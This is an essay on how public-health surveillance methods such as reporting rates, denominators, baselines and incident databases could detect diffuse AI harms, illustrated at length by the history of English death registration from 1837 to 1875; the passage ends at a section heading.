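# Detecting diffuse harms from AI across a population before they become entrenched

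## What a diffuse harm is and what it takes to count one

A diffuse harm affects many people, each only slightly or rarely, so it shows up in totals rather than in single incidents. Smoke from power stations causes this kind of harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) may too, because a handful of systems now reach very large populations and a small fault in one of them repeats wherever people use it. Detecting such harm requires counting, and AI researchers have begun to borrow methods from public-health statistics to do it.

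In an invented example, two million adults in a country ask a chatbot about their aches and pains. In an ordinary year, 5 in every 10,000 adults reach hospital dangerously late with appendicitis, which makes 1,000 late cases among these users. Suppose the chatbot's answers are slightly too reassuring, and the rate rises to 6 in 10,000, or 1,200 cases. A family doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them users, used to see about five such cases in five years and now sees six, which no doctor would notice. None of the 1,200 patients can tell whether they are among the 200 whom the chatbot delayed or the 1,000 who would have waited anyway. A journalist would find nothing new to report in any single case. But a yearly count of about 1,000 varies by chance by only 30 or so in either direction, so anyone who had the national total would see that the 200 extra cases needed explaining.

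### The terms

In public health, *surveillance* means continuously collecting and analyzing data on harm in order to act on it, not spying on individuals. It starts from a *case definition*, the written rule for which events count. In the example, the rule has to specify how many hours after the first pain count as late. If hospitals changed that threshold from 48 hours to 24, the total would jump even though nobody was any sicker.

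The *numerator* is the number of harmful events counted, here 1,200. The *denominator* is the population, time or amount of use in which those events could have happened, here two million adults over one year. For a car it would be miles driven, and for hiring software the number of applications. The *baseline* is the number of harmful events expected without the AI system, here 1,000. The excess of 200 measures the chatbot's effect only if nothing else that affects the count, such as the number of ambulances, changed in the same year.

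*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) asks analysts to settle most of this before they count anything, by filling in a fixed question: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events occur per period? Deciding first matters because the choices change the rate. "Adults who use the chatbot" and "adults who ask the chatbot about stomach pain" are both reasonable denominators, but the second gives a much higher rate from the same 1,200 patients.

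*Exposure* is contact with an AI system, and it can be personal or ambient. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot for advice. Ambient exposure happens through other people's decisions. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot may still have an insurance claim judged by software, or wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm ranked the patients.

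Both forms are hard to measure. Companies' usage records cover only their own users, and Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Surveys can sample the wider population, and one survey of 1,163 US adults found that 57 per cent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health outcomes, so the data on exposure and the data on harm are in separate records.

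### Three factors behind every count

Every count of reported harm is a product of three things:

recorded events = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting rate

The *reporting rate* is the share of harmful events that are recorded. Mengesha and colleagues separate these three factors, as does *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Sean McGregor worked on both papers. He started the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of AI failures, so the warning about raw counts comes partly from someone who helps produce them.

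Take a harm that its victims can recognise, such as a wrong dose of medicine read off a chatbot. The numbers are again invented.

| | Users | Harm per 10,000 users a year | Harmful events | Reporting rate | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 million | 1 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Use doubles | 4 million | 1 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Answers get worse | 2 million | 2 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
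| Press takes an interest | 2 million | 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| All three change | 8 million | 2 | 1,600 | 1.25% | 20 |

The record doubles in each of the last four rows, even though nobody is worse off than before in one of them. In the last row, the harm has grown eightfold while reporters have lost interest.

Published counts of AI incidents rarely come with figures for how much AI was used or what share of incidents was reported. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of a yearly statistical survey of the field, gives the AI Incident Database's total as 362 incidents in 2025 against 233 in 2024, a rise of 55 per cent. In TIME, Booth (2026) presented the same database's rising totals as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. The rise could mean that harm increased or that AI's potential for harm became clearer, but the totals aren't enough to tell which, because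 use of AI grew steeply over the same years and the reporting rate was changing too.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, notes that public attention brings in more reports of AI failures, while growing familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. It suggests, as a guess, that under-reporting outweighs the extra reports by a wide margin. The count also depends on the editors' workload. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new entries between May and July 2026, some of which came from editors working through older news.

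The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second database. At a conference in January, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising in number but holding steady as a share of all news events about AI. Using the share removes some of the effect of press attention, but it does not supply the denominator needed for a rate of harm, since a year with many product launches would lower the share without making anyone safer.

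Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations a year, among US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, drew a reply that encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. Using OpenAI's published percentages, user numbers and web-traffic shares, they estimated that 2.4 million of 4 million conversations on the subject drew such a reply in 2024, and 4 million of 12 million did in 2025. The total harm therefore rose by two thirds while the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60 to 33 per cent. After they removed duplicates and general articles, the OECD's database held one such case for 2024 and a harm count of four for 2025.

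The two counts measure different things, since most bad replies lead to nothing that a newspaper would print, but the gap gives an idea of how small a reporting rate can be. The estimates are also rough. OpenAI measured its failure percentages on what it calls challenging conversations, which probably makes the totals too high, and the researchers applied those percentages to every other company's chatbots. Their simulation gave a 59 per cent chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell, and a nearly one-in-three chance that there was no clear answer.

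### What news-based databases pick up

Both databases draw on news articles. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named people had made 4,932, mostly by passing on articles they came across. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automatic process. A commercial service gathers over 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events in them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and the rest. The system adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

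According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event must pass six filters to enter such a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definitions. Because the losses multiply, a harm with an even chance at each filter gets through one time in 64. A chatbot's shocking output that goes viral in the United States passes easily, as does a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. As an example of a harm that fails, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone having named the pattern. Late appendicitis passes the first filter, because hospitals diagnose it, but fails the second, because no one recognises AI as the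 cause.

Definitions of an incident also exclude slow harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, both define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC also requires it to be "sudden". A loss of skill over several years has no single date, so it fits neither definition. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says its sources probably under-count dependency and subtle persuasion for this reason. It adds that every account in its collection comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, not from a child.

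*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes harms that are spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". It calls them among the most pressing harms to identify and the hardest to compare. The database includes such harms, but they are difficult to date and count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database's editors could not say when the incident began or ended, or whether to count it once or once for every family. A database that counts it once gives it the same weight as a single offensive translation.

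Incident databases favour English-language cases, though some do so more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, finds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and miss incidents the press did not cover. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses an automatic search, covers more countries but still favours dramatic events. On 1 December 2026, its roughly 19,500 entries included faked photographs of actors in South Korea and Egypt, a warning from the army of Bangladesh, and cyberattacks on the Canadian government.

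One entry that day did concern a slow harm. Parents from eight US states had sued Google, alleging that its Gemini tools in school software erode pupils' critical thinking. The entry was included because the lawsuit had a specific date, which the gradual erosion it alleges does not.

The databases are still useful. Mengesha and colleagues treat them as a lower bound, reasoning that the true harm cannot be less than what the press has already documented. How much greater the true harm is remains mostly unknown, except for self-driving cars, where compulsory crash reports allow a check. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 entries and concluded that the collection is more valuable as a record of how companies and the public respond to failures than as a source of technical lessons.

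Better news-gathering would not help detect a harm like the late appendicitis, because a reporting rate near zero keeps the number of recorded cases near zero however large the other two factors grow. The alternative is to count every late case, rather than only reports of AI harm, and compare the total with the baseline. This works even if nobody at the hospital suspects the chatbot. However, it cannot identify which patients make up the 200 excess cases, and the comparison is the only evidence linking those cases to the chatbot.

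### Why the count has to come early

A harm is *entrenched* when habits, institutions or markets have adapted so much to its cause that removing it has become difficult. An employer who has stopped hiring trainees can start again, but will have no one to promote for some years.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost, and he preferred technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct at little expense.

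The appendicitis example illustrates the first half of the dilemma. With 20,000 users, the chatbot raises the number of late cases from 10 a year to 12, but chance moves such a count by about 3. With 200,000 users, it raises the number from 100 to 120, against a chance variation of 10, which is enough to raise a suspicion. The excess is well above chance variation only when the number of users approaches half a million. So even a perfect count cannot reveal a rare harm until a great many people have been exposed to its cause. This may be less of an obstacle for AI than it was for older technologies. Parikh and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Enough people can be exposed within weeks to show an effect, provided that somebody is already recording the outcome and knows its baseline.

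*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience since 1980 refutes the bleakest form of the dilemma. Coal-fired power is deeply entrenched and its harm is diffuse, with an estimated 23,600 deaths from respiratory illness in the United States in 2004. By 2010, tighter controls had reduced the estimated annual toll to 13,200. The article puts the eventual toll of the Chernobyl reactor fire, a far more visible event, at about 4,000 deaths.

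On this account, regulators did well when they already understood how a technology caused harm, as with known pollutants. They did worse when the risk depended on how people changed their behaviour in response, or when the technology's capabilities were broad and ill-defined. Much of the diffuse harm that people fear from AI is of the latter two kinds.

Genus and Stirling warn against reading Collingridge as calling only for monitoring, since he also wanted societies to keep alternatives open and to distrust experts with a stake in the outcome. They also point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, which anyone choosing a denominator has to do.

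Counts of this kind are usually compared to nineteenth-century death registration. The English registers, begun in 1837, recorded each death whether or not anyone suspected a common cause, and the census supplied the population figures needed to calculate death rates. Officials could then show that more people were dying in one district than in another of the same size, and use the difference to argue for new laws.

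## How death registration in England led to law, 1837 to 1875

The English registers were first used for legal purposes, to prove family relationships and help property pass to the right heirs. William Farr, a doctor who summarised the entries for the government, later used them to work out how many people died in each part of the country and how many of those deaths better conditions might have prevented. In 1848 Parliament made a high death rate grounds for sending an inspector to a town, and by 1875 every district in England and Wales had a health authority. Historians disagree about how much the registers contributed to these changes.

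### From a death to a table

Parliament passed the registration Act in 1836, and it came into force on 1 July 1837. Boards of guardians, the local bodies that ran poor relief, divided the country into districts and appointed a registrar for each. In his first annual report (1839), Thomas Lister, the first Registrar-General, counted 2,193 registrars. Nearly half were already Poor Law officers, and about a quarter were medical men.

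After a death, the registrar asked someone who had been present, or who had attended the last illness, for the details, and that person had to answer. If there was nobody suitable, the duty passed to the occupier of the house, and the master of a workhouse, prison or hospital counted as its occupier. This was a *reporting mandate*, a legal duty to report specified events to a specified body. The registrar recorded the dead person's age, sex, occupation, and place and cause of death. Every three months he copied his entries for a superintendent registrar, who checked the copies against the originals and posted them to the General Register Office in London. Clerks there examined every entry, and in the first year they sent registrars 10,831 letters about their returns.

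The cause of death was harder to get, because no doctor had a legal duty to supply it. Lister persuaded the heads of three medical bodies to pledge to give "an authentic name of the fatal disease". He also asked practitioners across the country to leave a short written statement with the family, which the registrar could copy into a column with room for about ten words. An 1874 law required doctors to sign a certificate, and the *Births and Deaths Registration Act 1926* later made them deliver it to the registrar themselves.

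Farr then had to decide which of these descriptions meant the same disease, in effect writing the case definitions. He counted two diseases under one heading if many doctors confused them, because he thought a table should not make finer distinctions than the observations behind it. He therefore grouped most heart diseases together. (Whether to record a death as starvation became a separate dispute.) He put epidemic, endemic and contagious diseases in their own class, because deaths from them varied most from place to place and so best indicated how healthy a place was.

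Farr's first abstract covered 141,607 deaths from the last six months of 1837. In the accompanying letter, he argued for counting deaths rather than describing disease in general terms, as physicians usually did. Thomas Sydenham, a famous seventeenth-century London doctor, had written that smallpox "prevailed a little" in 1661. London's parish clerks, who kept rough weekly lists of deaths, recorded 1,246 from smallpox that year and only 38 in 1666. Farr thought the clerks had the better method, even though they carried it out badly.

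He dated the letter 6 May 1839, sixteen months after the last of the deaths it covered. The office became much quicker, and by 1864, when Farr wrote a long supplement to the Registrar-General's twenty-fifth report, it was issuing weekly tables and quarterly reports as well as annual ones.

The census, which counted the population every ten years, supplied the denominator for death rates. *Constructing vital statistics* (Eyler, 2002) describes how Farr's first three reports compared groups of town and country districts with about the same number of people. Critics could object that the two populations differed in age, since a place with many infants and old people will have many deaths however clean it is. The 1841 census let Farr answer them by calculating death rates separately for each age. He had to estimate the population between censuses. For the 1850s he averaged the populations of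 1851 and 1861, and warned that this made the death rate of a fast-growing district look slightly too low.

Farr could also trace a death rate back to individual deaths, because each total was made up of individual entries. In the 1850s, women aged 25 to 35 were dying at an unusually high rate in Crickhowell, a mining district in Wales. Farr looked up the causes and found that many had died in childbirth, 56 of them in ten years among 8,808 births. He printed 27 of the entries, from three of those years. One was for a miner's wife of 30 who died of exhaustion after delivering twins. The informant, who could not write, signed the entry with a mark.

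### The healthy districts

Farr needed a baseline to calculate how many deaths a town's conditions had caused. By the mid-1850s he had chosen 63 registration districts where no more than 17 people in every 1,000 died each year. Lewis-Faning (1930), in *A Survey of the Mortality in Dr Farr's 63 Healthy Districts*, says these death rates covered 1849 to 1853, when the rate for England and Wales was 21.7. In all but two of the districts, more people worked in farming than in industry. Farr's average for the group was 17.5, so he must have ignored fractions when he applied the limit.

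This baseline was appealing because ordinary English people were already achieving it. As early as 1839, Farr had argued that England and Wales could have 30,000 fewer deaths a year if everyone adopted hygienic measures that some places already used. Using the healthy districts, he could calculate how many deaths in any town were above their level, and he treated these as deaths that better conditions would have prevented.

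For example, the City of London Union, a Poor Law district in the old centre of the capital, had 56,844 inhabitants in 1841 and 8,490 deaths in the seven years from 1838 to 1844, according to a table by the City's Medical Officer of Health. That is an average of 1,213 deaths a year, or 21.3 per 1,000. At 17 per 1,000, there would have been 966 a year, so the excess was 247 deaths a year, or about 1,700 over the seven years.

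In 1864 Farr did a more careful calculation for thirty large town districts with 2.5 million people between them. For each age group he worked out how many deaths there would have been at the healthy districts' rate, and then added up the results:

expected deaths = sum over all ages of (townspeople of that age × healthy-district death rate at that age)

These towns had about 336,000 children under five. At the healthy districts' death rate of roughly 40 per 1,000, about 13,500 of them would have died each year, but 33,900 did. Across all ages, the expected number of deaths was 38,459 a year and the actual number was 71,194, an excess of 32,735. Comparing overall death rates would have given an excess of only about 26,600, because young adults, who seldom die, moved to the towns for work. Recalculating rates like this to compare populations of different make-up is a form of *standardisation*.

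Farr's figures do not establish his claim that the whole excess "may be justly ascribed to the unfavourable sanitary conditions" of the towns. They show how many more people died in the towns, but the towns differed from farming country in many ways besides sanitation. Elsewhere in the same supplement, Farr blamed the early deaths of London's working men partly on dusty workshops and heavy drinking. Hospitals also drew sick people from the country, and until 1911 registrars generally counted a death where it happened rather than where the person had lived. None of this would account for a death rate nearly twice the expected one, but a town with perfect sewers could still have had an excess.

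The limit of 17 was also crude. Lewis-Faning points out that Farr picked his districts without adjusting their death rates for age, and that 177 districts had adjusted rates below 17 in the 1850s. Not every district stayed healthy. Guisborough, in Yorkshire, qualified in 1849–53, when it was a farming area. Then industry arrived, its population grew from 22,128 to 39,016 between 1861 and 1871, and its death rate rose from 20.3 to 24.8.

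As the country became healthier, later statisticians tightened the standard to an age-adjusted 15 deaths per 1,000 people for the 1880s and 14 for the 1890s. Local officials used it too. In 1880 the Medical Officer of Health for Whitechapel, in London's East End, repeated Farr's finding that for every million births, about 285,000 more children died before the age of five in Liverpool than in the healthy districts.

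### The 23-per-1,000 trigger

Before Farr settled on 17, Parliament had already put a much higher death rate into law. Section 8 of the *Public Health Act 1848* allowed a new General Board of Health to send an inspector to a town on either of two grounds. One was a petition from a tenth of the inhabitants who paid the poor rate, the local tax that funded poor relief, with a minimum of thirty signatures. The other was an average of more than 23 deaths a year per 1,000 people over at least seven years, according to the Registrar-General's returns. This second ground is a *trigger*, a published level of measured harm at which a body may or must act. Neither ground obliged the Board to act, because the Act let it send an inspector "if and when they shall think fit".

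A rate of 23 was close to the national average, which Farr put at 22.4 for the years 1838 to 1854. The trigger therefore picked out towns that were worse than usual, whereas the healthy districts showed what was possible. In the City of London Union, there would have had to be 1,307 deaths a year to reach it. With 1,213, the Union could have about 1,700 excess deaths in seven years, by Farr's later standard, without giving the Board any reason to look. (The Act did not apply to the City in any case.)

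The result also depended on where officials drew the boundary. The Union held less than half of the City's people. The Spectator (1948) gives the City as a whole 125,500 residents and a death rate of 30 per 1,000 in 1848, well above the trigger. Part of the gap may come from the different dates, but a district's death rate averages its healthy and unhealthy streets, so it is always lower than the rate in the worst ones.

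Averaging over seven years made the figure steadier. In a town of 5,000 people, a rate of 23 per 1,000 means 115 deaths a year, and chance moves that by about 11, or 2 per 1,000. Averaged over seven years, the chance variation is less than 1 per 1,000. But averaging also caused delays. Registration began in mid-1837, so no town had seven full years of figures until mid-1844. If a town's rate then jumped from 20 to 30 and stayed there, its seven-year average would not pass 23 until the third year.

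Even then, a high death rate led only to an inquiry. The inspector announced his visit in newspapers and on church doors at least fourteen days ahead, and heard witnesses in public on drainage, water supply and burial grounds. After he reported, local people had at least a month to comment in writing. If ratepayers had petitioned for the inquiry, the government could usually apply the Act by an order of the Privy Council, as long as the town's existing boundaries were suitable and no local Act already covered the same matters. If they had not petitioned, the Board could only draft a provisional order, and Parliament had to pass another Act before the order took effect.

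Historians describe this power differently. Fee and Brown, in *The Public Health Act of 1848*, write that the Board could create local boards of health "compulsorily" where the death rate was above 23 per 1,000. Bastos (2024), in *Eradicating the germs of pauperism*, writes that the Board could not impose them on places that had none. The wording of the Act falls between the two. The Board could start the process without the ratepayers' consent, but it had no duty to do so and needed Parliament's approval to complete it.

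In practice the Board rarely used the trigger, and most places that came under the Act early on had asked to. They tended to be small towns that were already fairly healthy and whose ratepayers were willing to pay, and they were seldom the places with the highest death rates. The first fifteen to petition had fewer than 18,000 inhabitants on average. Croydon, a town of about 20,000 people some twelve miles south of London, was one of the pioneers, and its new board was the first to install a continuous piped water supply and a system for removing sewage.

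### Whether action had to wait for registration

People acted on mortality five years before the state began registering deaths. Cholera reached Sunderland in October 1831, and during that year and the next, according to Bastos, towns and parishes set up around 1,200 local boards of health to fight it. Observers with local figures could already show that the disease killed far more people in working-class districts than in wealthy ones.

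Comparable death rates existed before civil registration. Eyler gives much of the credit for Farr's methods to Thomas Rowe Edmonds, an actuary who worked from parish burial records and the ages recorded in the 1821 census. In the mid-1830s, Edmonds published death rates by age group for every English county and six large towns in the medical journal *The Lancet*. Some counties had twice the death rate of others.

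Cholera, though, was not a diffuse harm, because it could kill within twelve hours of the first symptoms and everybody knew when it had arrived. Bastos notes that it killed about as many people as smallpox, typhus or tuberculosis, which caused no such panic because people were used to them. Once the epidemic was over, in December 1832, the government dissolved its central board and the local boards' powers expired. A frightening outbreak could therefore bring about action without registers, but only while the fear lasted. The episode does not show that anyone would have acted on the steady excess of infant deaths in Liverpool.

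The passing of the 1848 Act is harder to interpret, because the registers and cholera both contributed. Farr had been publishing his tables for nine years, and several attempts at legislation had failed. Cholera then returned across Europe, reaching Moscow by June 1848 and Hamburg and Paris by September. Parliament passed the Act on the last day of August. Fee and Brown present the approaching epidemic as the reason the government finally acted. An article from the Historical Association also treats the epidemics, up to that of 1866, as a force behind the sanitary system that existed by the end of the century. On this evidence, cholera explains the Act's timing but not its rule about 23 deaths per 1,000, which would have been impossible without national registration.

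The reformers had other evidence too. In 1838 three doctors working for the Poor Law Commission, the body in charge of poor relief, described the filth in London's poor districts and argued that removing it would cost less than the disease it caused, counting lost work and relief for widows and orphans. Edwin Chadwick, the Commission's secretary, published a report in 1842 that sold more than 100,000 copies. It relied mostly on accounts of living conditions from all over the country, which readers could picture more easily than an excess of four deaths per 1,000. It also used average ages at death, which proved a poor way to compare places.

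The best argument for the registers is that they continued after the inquiries and epidemics ended. *The G.R.O. and the Public Health Movement in Britain, 1837–1914* (2012) describes how the General Register Office used weekly and quarterly bulletins of comparative death rates to promote the sanitary reformers' policies. In Eyler's view, Farr's forty years of reports did much to sustain interest in the slow work of making cities safer.

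This also means that the people doing the counting were campaigners. Farr wanted sanitary reform before he had any registers, and a sceptical ratepayer had some reason to distrust his conclusions. But Farr printed his figures alongside his conclusions. Garrison, Morton and Norman note in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works* that a reviewer of the first report praised it for this, since readers could use the figures to test his conclusions.

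The claim that mortality could be acted on only once it was registered is therefore too strong. Action against a sudden epidemic did not require registration, and the unused trigger shows that registration alone was not enough to bring action against everyday disease. But registration made the excess deaths from everyday disease visible in every district, year after year, so reformers had a case to make between epidemics.

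### The end of the Board and the Act of 1875

The General Board was weak from the start. Parliament gave it three members and a life of about five years, and the Treasury had to approve the number of inspectors it appointed. Chadwick, one of the three members, complained repeatedly that he lacked money, staff and cooperation from other public bodies. When the Board's term ended, Parliament refused to renew it in its existing form, and Chadwick had to retire. A replacement continued from year to year until 1858, when its work passed to other parts of government.

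Fee and Brown give two explanations for the hostility to the 1848 Act. The historian George Rosen blamed vested interests, who spoke of property rights and freedom but mainly wanted to avoid regulation. Christopher Hamlin and Sally Sheard think this is too simple. Local people had real disagreements about who should plan a sewer, who should pay for it, and whether a city or the factory upstream was responsible for a dirty river. The Act did not settle these questions, and nobody yet knew which arrangements would work. The pattern of early petitions fits both accounts, since a small town has fewer interests to overcome and fewer authorities to reconcile. There was also reason to doubt the experts, because under Chadwick, London's sewers discharged straight into the Thames, which helped spread cholera.

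Parliament eventually stopped making local action depend on petitions or death rates. From 1872, districts throughout England and Wales had to appoint a medical officer of health, as London's districts already did. The Public Health Act of 1875 then divided the whole country into urban and rural sanitary districts, each with its own authority and a medical officer to investigate why people were dying.

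The national death rate began to fall at about the same time, more than thirty years after registration began. Lewis-Faning's figures give deaths per 1,000 people a year, without adjustment for age:

| | England and Wales | Liverpool registration district |
|---|---|---|
| 1851–60 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 1861–70 | 22.5 | 38.6 |
| 1871–80 | 21.4 | 33.6 |
| 1881–90 | 19.1 | 33.1 |
| 1891–1900 | 18.2 | 33.2 |
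| 1901–10 | 15.4 | 30.5 |

Towns improved at different rates. London's death rate fell from 25 per 1,000 in the 1840s to 24 in the 1850s, while central Liverpool's was almost the same in the 1890s as forty years earlier. The Liverpool district covered only the crowded middle of the city, so it is an extreme case, but officials had known from Farr's earliest reports how many people were dying there.

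It is also uncertain how much of the national fall was due to sanitary law. The Spectator credited John Simon, the government's chief medical officer, and his colleagues, and thought their work was just beginning to lower the death rate when he resigned in 1876. The timing fits, but between the 1850s and the 1900s the death rate in Farr's healthy districts also fell by about 30 per cent, almost exactly as much as in the country as a whole. These districts were mostly farming areas that had never had the worst of the towns' problems. The Act of 1875 covered them too, so sanitary improvements may have helped, but so large a fall in places Farr had chosen for their good health suggests that something besides town sewers was lowering the death rate.

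## Disputes over what the registers recorded: starvation, missing entries and cholera

Farr's death rates depended on what relatives, doctors, registrars and clerks had decided about each death. People disputed those decisions from his first report onwards, beginning with a quarrel about hunger.

### Hunger as a cause of death

Of the 141,607 deaths in that report, Farr attributed 63 to starvation, or about one in 2,250. He added that hunger killed many more people than this, usually by bringing on disease. Edwin Chadwick objected. As secretary of the Poor Law Commission, he ran the system meant to keep destitute people alive, so every death from starvation looked like a failure by his officials. Opponents of the new poor law of 1834, which had made it harder to get help outside a workhouse, were already saying that it starved the poor.

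In *Could you starve to death in England in 1839?* (American Journal of Public Health, 1995), the historian Christopher Hamlin describes the disagreement between Farr and Chadwick. Farr thought hunger contributed significantly to many deaths, but Chadwick wanted him to concentrate on the diseases people actually died from.

Farr's view came from what Hamlin calls "constitutional" theories of disease, which held that hunger, cold and overwork wear the body down until it dies of an illness it might otherwise have survived. Hamlin illustrates these theories with the evidence doctors gave about children working in factories. If a starved labourer dies of typhus, the register entry "typhus" is accurate, but it doesn't explain why he died and his better-fed neighbour recovered. Few people die of hunger alone, so a register that counts only those few will show almost no deaths from hunger, even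 in a year when thousands of people cannot afford bread.

The best argument for Chadwick's side is that a doctor can observe a fever but has to guess how much hunger contributed to a death. Cold, drink and overwork contribute too. If each counts as a cause whenever it may have contributed, the totals will depend on the opinions of whoever fills in the form. Farr was also working from written entries about people he had never seen. He grouped most heart diseases together out of caution, and Chadwick could fairly have asked him to be as cautious about hunger.

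The choice mattered for policy. Suppose 100 hungry people and 100 well-fed people catch the same fever from a filthy street, and 20 of the hungry and 10 of the well-fed die. A register of immediate causes would list 30 deaths from fever and none from hunger. Cleaning the street in time would have prevented all 30 deaths, and feeding the hungry would have prevented 10 of them. Either measure would have saved those 10 people, but a table with one column for the cause of death has to put them under either fever or hunger. Its readers will be more inclined to pay for drains if it lists fever, and for food if it lists hunger.

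Chadwick went on to campaign for drains. Hamlin treats the quarrel as an early case of a tension that persists in public health between controlling infectious disease and dealing with the social and economic conditions that make people ill. Chadwick's obvious interest in keeping starvation out of the tables is a reason to check his argument carefully, but the difficulty he raised remains.

Tracing a death further back can also turn into assigning blame. Henry Rumsey's *Essays and Papers on Some Fallacies of Statistics* (1875) repeats a story that the lawyer Joseph Napier told a congress in Dublin to show that inquests could be worse than useless. After someone in Ireland died from famine, a coroner's jury returned a verdict of wilful murder against Lord John Russell, who was prime minister for much of the famine. The jury had ruled on who was responsible, which a table of diseases cannot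 show.

Rumsey, a doctor and sanitary reformer, suggested recording the two kinds of information separately. Doctors would give only the immediate cause of death on the medical certificate, using a name from an official list, and could describe earlier illnesses and their causes on a separate form. A register of harm should likewise have separate fields for the immediate cause and the suspected underlying cause, so that a case of appendicitis treated late is recorded as appendicitis whether or not anyone suspects that a chatbot contributed to the delay.

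### Births and deaths that escaped the register

Births were registered less completely than deaths. Until 1874 parents in England had no enforceable duty to report a birth unless the registrar asked them about it. According to Rumsey, the census commissioners admitted that at least 369,489 births had gone unregistered in ten years, and officials put the shortfall at nearly 6 per cent. The statistician Sargant thought it was 7½ per cent. Later estimates, which are indirect and very approximate, suggest it was between 8 and 9 per cent in the early 1840s.

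These gaps matter most for infant mortality, the number of children who die before their first birthday for every 1,000 born. A baby's death may be registered even if the birth was not, and the baby is then counted among the deaths but not the births. The figures below are invented, except that 6 per cent is roughly the official estimate of missing births. In every row, 100,000 children are born and 15,000 die in their first year.

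| | Registered births | Registered infant deaths | Apparent deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 100,000 | 15,000 | 150 |
| 6% of births missing | 94,000 | 15,000 | 160 |
| 12% of births missing | 88,000 | 15,000 | 170 |
| 6% of births and 1,000 deaths missing | 94,000 | 14,000 | 149 |

Missing 6 per cent of births nationally adds 10 deaths per 1,000 to the death rate. Differences between places are a bigger problem, since a town that misses 12 per cent of births will appear to have a higher death rate than one that misses 6 per cent, even if their children are equally healthy. Rumsey complained that the shortfall varied from district to district by an unknown amount, so nobody could correct for it.

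In the last row the two errors nearly cancel out. Farr hoped for a similar offset in the death rate of infants. He thought the rate for children born at full term should exclude premature babies, who accounted for 7.3 per cent of deaths under the age of one. He had no means of removing them, but thought they probably more than made up for the full-term babies who died soon after birth and were never registered. Rumsey doubted that balancing one error against another would satisfy "the honest seeker for truth". Farr's argument might hold for the whole country but fail in a particular town.

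Using the census instead of the birth register did not solve the problem. Sargant calculated that the census count of children under one was too low by about 12 per cent for boys and 10½ per cent for girls. A 12 per cent shortfall would make the boys' death rate look nearly 14 per cent too high. Farr replied that many of these babies were in the census under the wrong age, because parents described a child in its first year as "one". If so, death rates for all children under five would be more accurate than rates for babies alone. Rumsey thought neither man had settled the matter. He noted that some parents had a reason to overstate a child's age, since the law restricted the employment of young children in factories.

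England also did not register stillbirths, and people could bring a baby for burial as stillborn without proving that it had never lived. Edwin Lankester, the coroner for Middlesex, warned that this gave women with accomplices an easy way to get rid of a child without an inquiry. Leaving stillbirths out of the case definition gave anyone who wanted to hide a baby's death a reason to describe it as a stillbirth.

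The register of deaths was much more complete, but the causes it gave were often unreliable. Farr found that in 1858 the registers gave no cause at all for 8,734 deaths, just under 2 per cent of the total. For about 20 per cent, nobody with professional qualifications had described the illness. Rumsey estimated that in 1862 more than 50,000 people were buried without a medical account of why they had died, excluding about 22,000 deaths that went to coroners. His figure is rough because he assumed that the proportions of 1858 still held.

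Rumsey believed that the uncertified deaths were most common in the crowded towns of the north, where people often relied on unlicensed healers, and among the infants of the poor. Reformers therefore had the weakest evidence about causes of death where they needed it most.

When a cause did appear, it might not mean much. An official pamphlet of 1845 had listed entries such as "twist in the bowels", "giving out of the heart" and "morbosity". These had become rarer by Rumsey's time, but coroners' juries still returned "found dead", "natural causes" and occasionally "visitation of God". A verdict of natural causes could conceal an epidemic, a starvation or a poisoning. Doctors who did know the cause were sometimes reluctant to put it in writing. One told a medical meeting in Glasgow that a great many certificates were worded "in a manner to please the friends". (An employer who gives a reason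 for laying people off also has an audience in mind.)

### The Act of 1874 and Rumsey's alternative

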